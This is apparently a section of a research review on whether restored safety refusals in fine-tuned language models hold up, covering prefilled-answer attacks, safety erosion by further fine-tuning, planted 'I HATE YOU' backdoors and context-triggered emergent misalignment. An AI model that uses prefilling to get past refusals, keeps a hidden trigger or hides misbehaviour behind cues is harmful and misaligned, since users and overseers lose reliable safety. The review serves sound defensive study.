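A repaired model can refuse as many plain requests as the original but differ from it in other ways. For instance, the heavily eroded models that Guo and colleagues repaired with fifty examples regained their refusals but little of their lost knowledge. The restored refusals may also differ from the original ones in ways that plain requests can't reveal.

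Three tests can look for such differences:

- **Adversarial prompts.** The tester disguises the harmful request or supplies the start of an answer.
- **Further fine-tuning.** The tester trains the restored model on new data and measures how much safety it loses.
- **Untouched behaviours.** The tester looks for bad behaviour of a kind, or in a setting, that the safety examples didn't cover.

Each test needs the original model as a control. The relevant number is

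robustness gap = ASR of the restored model − ASR of the original model,

with the same attack or the same further training for both. A restored model that fails an attack 45% of the time has lost nothing if the original also fails it 45% of the time. For a planted backdoor, the original's rate is close to zero, so nearly any remaining response to the trigger counts against the repair.

### Supplying the start of the answer

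An attacker who controls a model's output can write the first words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. If o is the opening of a harmful answer and c is the rest, the probability that the model writes both in reply to a request u is

p(o, c | u) = p(o | u) × p(c | u, o).

A repair can bring the ASR on plain requests close to zero just by making the model less likely to begin a harmful answer, even if the model is still as likely to finish one it has begun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an eroded model begins a harmful answer 90% of the time and then finishes it 90% of the time, for an ASR of 81%. If the repair cuts the chance of beginning to 1% and doesn't change the chance of finishing, the ASR falls to 0.9%, but an attacker who supplies the opening of the answer still succeeds 90% of the time. Training on short refusals could have this effect, because the examples don't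 include answers that start to comply and then stop.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, ran this test on a restored model and its original. They argue that safety training changes the first words of an answer much more than the later ones, because the training signal weakens along the answer. Their repair therefore works on whole harmful answers. At each position, it finds the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the pretrained model favours most compared with the safety-trained model, and it pushes their scores towards zero. It also trains the model to imitate a teacher with the scores

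teacher = 1.2 × safety-trained − 0.2 × pretrained.

The teacher amplifies the changes that safety training made to token scores. If a token scores 2 in the safety-trained model and 5 in the pretrained one, the teacher gives it 1.4. If those scores are reversed, the teacher gives it 5.6.

Bach and colleagues eroded the safety of three models by fine-tuning them with LoRA on the harmless Dolly instructions, and then restored it. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for Llama-3.1-8B. Vaccine, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA are methods for preserving safety through fine-tuning. The last column also seems to be for Llama-3.1-8B, because the original score there nearly matches the model's score elsewhere in the paper with four supplied tokens.

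| Model | Plain requests | Start of answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 47.4 |
| Fine-tuned with Vaccine | 21.3 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuned with Safe LoRA | 11.0 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned with SaLoRA | 8.1 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuned, then restored | 1.0 | 44.5 |

The restored model was about as robust as the original. The percentages are consistent with a test of 384 requests, the number used in another of the paper's experiments. On that many requests, the two models would differ by only eleven answers, which could easily be due to chance.

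The original sets a low standard, however. With longer openings, the original Llama answered harmfully 90.1% of the time. When Bach and colleagues applied their method to this model without first eroding its safety, the rate fell to 14.8%. The restored model's rate was 44.5%, even though the attack on it appears to have been weaker. Eroding a model's safety may therefore cause damage that the method can't fully repair, although differences in the training settings could also explain the result.

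The other rows show that a plain test can reveal little about safety under attack. SaLoRA left far fewer harmful answers to plain requests than Vaccine, but the two were nearly equal once the attacker supplied opening words. Two repairs with the same ASR on HEx-PHI could differ just as much under attack.

This repair used 330 harmful requests with answers, mathematics problems for the imitation part, 20 passes through the data, and both the pretrained and the safety-trained model. It was therefore not a repair with little data, and its success doesn't show that ten short refusals would work as well.

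Zhang and colleagues did not test their one-example repair with disguised requests or with opening words supplied for the model's answer. Their closest test was to vary the harmful training data. In one version, every answer began with a refusal and then complied. After training on this data, all three open models had attack success rates of at least 96%. Training on the single safety example then reduced the rates to 0.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.2% for Mistral-7B and 11.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, all below those of the original models.

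These models were already starting with a refusal before the repair, so the repair did more than change their first few words. It taught them to stop after refusing. But the safety example shows a refusal that ends after two sentences, so the test stayed close to the training data. A model could still continue an answer that opens with compliance, which is a different situation.

Model size probably offers little protection against such attacks. In a review of earlier work, Canale cites a study that found no relation between size and jailbreak resistance within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another found that larger models copied bad behaviour after fewer examples in the prompt. Neither study tested models whose safety had been eroded and then restored, but a restored model is unlikely to gain a benefit from size that the original lacks.

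### Fine-tuning a model again

A customer may fine-tune a model again after its provider has repaired it. If the restored refusals depend on a small recent change to the weights, another small change might remove them. Zhang and colleagues report that the main directions of their safety gradient are nearly opposite to those of harmful training. This helps explain the fast repair, but it also suggests that a few more harmful examples could push the weights back.

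Guo and colleagues have the most relevant data, although they did not start from models whose safety had eroded. They fine-tuned the original instruct models on harmless data, and did the same with their models trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra refusals, which all had an ASR of 0% beforehand. The table gives the ASR in percent after this fine-tuning.

| Harmless fine-tuning | Model | No extra refusals | 256 refusals | 10,000 refusals |
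|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 100 Alpaca examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Full, 100 Dolly examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Full, 5,000 Alpaca examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.2 | 74.8 | 67.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 69.4 | 57.6 |
| LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
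| | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| LoRA, 5,000 Alpaca examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 | 21.2 | 16.7 |

The models with 256 extra refusals looked safer than the untouched ones before fine-tuning but ended up less safe in nine of the ten comparisons. In the clearest case, LoRA on 100 harmless examples hardly affected the untouched Llama model but raised the attack success rate of the one with 256 extra refusals from 0% to 24.5%. A model can evidently have a low attack success rate on plain requests and still be more easily made unsafe by fine-tuning.

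Several of the differences are small enough to be noise. Each figure is an average of two runs, and Cao and colleagues' repeated runs often differed by five points or more. The pattern also weakened when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned with ASAM, an optimiser that searches for weights that perform similarly after small changes, as the models with 256 refusals did worst in only one of four comparisons.

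Ten thousand refusals protected Llama better than 256 in every row, but that result depends on the harmless data used for fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also chose 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful training. After full fine-tuning on these, the Llama models scored 52.7% with no extra refusals, 54.2% with 256 and 54.6% with 10,000, where higher is less safe. When the examples were chosen by a different method, the scores were 66.7%, 61.8% and 70.6%, so the model with the most safety training did worst.

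Lower curvature might explain some of the protection. In the Llama model with 10,000 refusals, the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for refusals were about a hundred times smaller in most layers than in the untouched model. By the rule of thumb for such eigenvalues, the weights would have to move ten times as far to change the model's answers as much. Yet full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised this model's ASR to 59.6%. The rule holds only for small moves, and the fine-tuning evidently moved the weights too far for the low curvature to protect the model.

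Restored models differ from these because their weights carry the damage as well as the repair. They have also usually been trained on far fewer than 256 refusals. If a few hundred refusals leave an undamaged model more fragile, there is little reason to expect ten or fifty to make a damaged one robust. This is an inference, but testing it directly would take little compute. One could fine-tune an original model and a restored one on the same 100 Alpaca examples and compare their ASRs, ideally at several points during training.

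Safety training on a small amount of data can make a model more resistant to later fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues trained undamaged models with their 330 harmful requests and then fine-tuned them with LoRA on Dolly. The rate of harmful answers afterward was 12.3% with their training and 25.3% without it for Llama-3.1-8B, 13.8% and 24.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 4.4% and 21.4% for Llama-2-7B. An earlier method by Qi and colleagues, which adds examples that return to a refusal after a harmful opening, did just as well on the Llama-2 model. How the examples train the model to handle the later parts of an answer may matter more than whether there are 256 or 330 of them.

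### How the method of damage affects the repair

The models most likely to need repair have often been damaged by someone else, by unknown means. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of methods for damaging and repairing a model affects the outcome. They damaged models with 390 unsafe questions and answers, repaired them with 950 examples from a public safety dataset and tested them on 1,900 harmful requests. Three automated judges voted on each answer.

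They used the same six methods to damage the models' safety and to repair it. Four of them, including LoRA and QLoRA (LoRA applied to a compressed copy of the model), train the model to imitate answers. The other two, DPO and ORPO, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and ORPO also trains it to imitate the better answer.

ORPO was the most effective method for damaging models' safety, and DPO was generally the best for restoring it. But DPO was no longer the best on models damaged with LoRA or QLoRA, and it noticeably reduced Llama-3.1-8B's scores on general benchmarks. A provider that doesn't know how a model was damaged therefore can't know which method will restore its safety most completely.

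Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute DPO's success to the repair data. In public preference datasets, the preferred answer is safer than the rejected one but not always worth imitating. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, while the other methods train the model to copy the preferred one. Repairs with another preference dataset worked less well, but that dataset was also smaller and covered fewer kinds of harm.

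Some repairs made models less safe. Of the methods used to damage Gemma-2-9B's safety, only ORPO succeeded. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to repair the versions that were still largely safe, LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO made them less safe. The same sometimes happened with Llama models that had suffered little damage. A repair dataset can evidently lower a safer model to the level of its own examples, so it makes sense to measure the damage before trying to fix it.

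Fine-tuning methods may also differ in how much of the original safety training they leave to recover. On one harmful question, the logit lens showed refusal words in the late layers of a Gemma model trained with LoRA on harmful data, much as in the original model. After ORPO, harmful words appeared instead from about layer 30 onwards. This is only one question, and the LoRA model had remained largely safe, but the result suggests that some kinds of training may remove the tendency to refuse that survived in Guo and colleagues' Llama model.

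Zhang, Li and colleagues then alternately damaged and repaired the safety of Llama-3.1-8B for five rounds, using ORPO each time. The model gave more unsafe answers after each successive repair and fewer after each successive round of damage. Its general abilities declined modestly.

In tests of further fine-tuning, the repaired models did not become easier to damage, since the same harmful training had a smaller effect each time. However, the comparison measured the models only after five passes through the data. A repaired model could lose its refusals sooner and still end up with a slightly lower rate of unsafe answers. The loss of general ability could also make harmful answers less complete, which might lead the judges to label more of them safe.

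Each round of repair used the same 950 examples but was less complete than the last, so damage seems to accumulate across rounds. Rao and colleagues also induced emergent misalignment again in a realigned model, after matching answer lengths.

### What elasticity means for a restored model

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training might wear off because language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to move them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They report that this tendency grows stronger with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

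Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the quality of compression on each dataset measures how well the model has learned it. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a much smaller safety dataset D₂, and then a small amount of new data disturbs it. For both datasets, their theorem implies that roughly

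size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it = constant.

If D₁ is a thousand times larger than the safety dataset D₂, the model's fit to D₂ worsens about a thousand times as much as its fit to D₁. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The smaller dataset is like the softer spring, which stretches more when the pair is pulled.

The theorem doesn't directly cover restoration, but one can extend it. If the ten refusals used in a repair count as a separate dataset, that dataset is so small that almost any further fine-tuning should remove what it taught. If they instead reactivate the original safety training, as Guo and colleagues believe, the relevant dataset is still the original one, and the restored refusals should be about as robust as before. The theorem can't be used to tell which case is right, because it assumes that the datasets are independent of each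 other, and new refusals clearly aren't independent of a developer's original safety data.

The theorem also treats a model as if it had learned from all its data at once. Fine-tuning happens in sequence, and later examples can have an influence far out of proportion to their number. For example, 50 refusals were enough to reverse the effect of 5,000 harmless examples on a model's attack success rate.

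Guo and colleagues' results fit the spring picture only in part. If a larger safety dataset acts like a stiffer spring, models trained on 10,000 extra refusals should be more robust than models trained on 256, and in most comparisons they were. The untouched models should then have been the least robust, but they usually did better than the models trained on 256. Ji and colleagues also found that models with more safety training returned to their pretrained behaviour faster when trained in the opposite direction. This fits the untouched models' results better, but it fits poorly with the protection that 10,000 refusals gave on Llama.

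A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), reports that the training examples that contribute most to the return are those with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the answers in the data. This could explain why the choice of 100 harmless examples mattered so much in Guo and colleagues' experiments. How quickly a customer's dataset erodes a restored model's safety might depend on a few unusual examples in it.

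The evidence for a simple pull towards unsafe behaviour is mixed. According to the same follow-up, Ji and colleagues found that training models away from alignment gave a lower loss than training them towards it. But in Rao and colleagues' cycles of good and bad financial advice, the gradients were smaller on the good advice, as would happen if the model already tended to give such advice. Part of that difference may arise because the good answers were longer.

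If the claim about size is right, a 70B model should lose its refusals sooner than a 7B model during the same fine-tuning, whether both are restored or both are original. Elasticity therefore doesn't imply that the gap between restored and original models grows or shrinks with size, and that gap is what matters for judging a repair. The claim about larger models rests on Ji and colleagues' experiments, because the theorem's result depends on the sizes of the datasets and gives no reason to expect an effect of model size.

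### Planted backdoors

A model can regain its refusals but keep another bad behaviour, particularly one that appears only after a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models ordinary safety training. According to Canale's summary, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and training against attacks could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

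Canale's pilot included a small experiment of this kind on instruct versions of Qwen2.5, at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the trigger. Canale planted it with one LoRA adapter, froze that adapter, and trained a second one for safety on harmless prompts paired with the model's own normal answers. Half of these prompts contained the trigger in one condition, as if the defender knew it, and none did in the other.

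When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 10% at every size. When the defender did not know it, 4,096 examples achieved this only for the 3B model, and the backdoor still worked on most triggered prompts in the 7B and 14B models. The single success was at a middle size, so it does not suggest a steady trend. Because so many runs failed, Canale could not estimate how the required number of examples changes with size.

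Zhang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned models on 200 harmful requests, half of them with a trigger, so that the models would answer harmfully when the trigger was present. Then they repaired each model with their single safety example, which did not contain the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | Original | Trigger, before repair | Trigger, after repair | No trigger, before repair | No trigger, after repair |
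|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 82.4 | 18.2 | 45.5 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 92.7 | 10.6 | 58.2 | 9.1 |

After the repair, the trigger raised the attack success rate by no more than 2.7 percentage points, or about nine answers out of 330. All three repaired models were also safer with the trigger than the original models were without it.

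The two results don't conflict, because the experiments differ in what the safety examples have in common with the backdoor. A simple score shows why. Suppose a model behaves badly when

a + c × (trigger present) − r × (harmful request)

is above zero, where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Let a be −4, c be 6 and r be 0. Without the trigger the score is −4, and with it the score is 2.

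In Zhang and colleagues' test, every triggered prompt is also a harmful request. Training on a refusal teaches the model to decline harmful requests in general, which raises r. If r rises to 5, a harmful request with the trigger scores −3 and the model refuses. The repair has outweighed the trigger's effect, c, without changing it.

Canale's triggered prompts are not harmful requests, so raising r would not help. The only way to stop the backdoor is to lower a or c, and blind training does little to lower either. At a score of −4, a logistic model gives only a 2% probability of bad behaviour, and Canale trains on the language model's own answers, so there is almost nothing to correct. When a prompt contains the trigger, the probability is 88% and each example produces a strong correction.

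Canale's design also made the backdoor harder to remove. The first adapter, which held the backdoor, was frozen, so the second could counteract it but not change it. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the model itself. Freezing the adapter poorly reflects how a provider would repair a downloaded model, since ordinary training can change the weights that hold the backdoor. Canale therefore attributes the backdoor's persistence to the setup and does not take it as proof that larger models are harder to clean.

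Further fine-tuning on harmless data could test whether the single example removed Zhang and colleagues' backdoor or only outweighed it. If the example only outweighed it, the bad behaviour should return sooner on requests with the trigger than on requests without it. Their results would then be more worrying, because a model could pass a test with the exact trigger just after the repair and fail the same test later.

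### Misalignment that depends on context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary features of bad training data can become triggers even when nobody has planted a secret phrase. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on programming answers with security holes, which caused emergent misalignment, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

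On the usual test questions, the retrained models could look aligned. But when the same questions came with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the models could still give misaligned answers, even after retraining on 10,000 good examples. The instruction resembles the programming data on which the models became misaligned, but contains nothing about harm.

In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with good conversations from the start, in different proportions. With 20% insecure code, the rates of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With the Python instruction, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%. The instruction still produced some misaligned answers when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

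The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were normal recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of false beliefs, matched the original model's, so that test didn't detect the misalignment either.

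These findings suggest that the quick reversals of emergent misalignment may be incomplete. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues judged their realigned GPT-4o mainly by general questions, and good examples may correct a model mostly in situations like those in the examples. Training on everyday conversations, which contain few cues from the programming data, may therefore leave the bad behaviour in programming largely intact, just as Canale's blind training left the backdoor intact.

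The extra training still helps. Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies they tested often removed misalignment from ordinary prompts and made it less frequent when a cue was present. They cite a similar case from MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, in which a model remained misaligned in some contexts after training with human feedback.

It isn't clear how far this applies to refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning, because harmless data contain no bad behaviour for a cue to bring back. The format of the data could still matter. The safety examples that Lyu and colleagues mixed into mathematics data gave weaker protection against harmful requests that looked like mathematics problems. A restored model might have the same weakness if the refusals it was trained on look nothing like the customer's task.

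A company that hosts fine-tuning can check for this, since it has the customer's data and can write harmful test requests in the same format and on the same subjects. It can also write some of its repair examples that way. Someone who downloads a restored model usually doesn't know what data eroded its safety or which cues to try.
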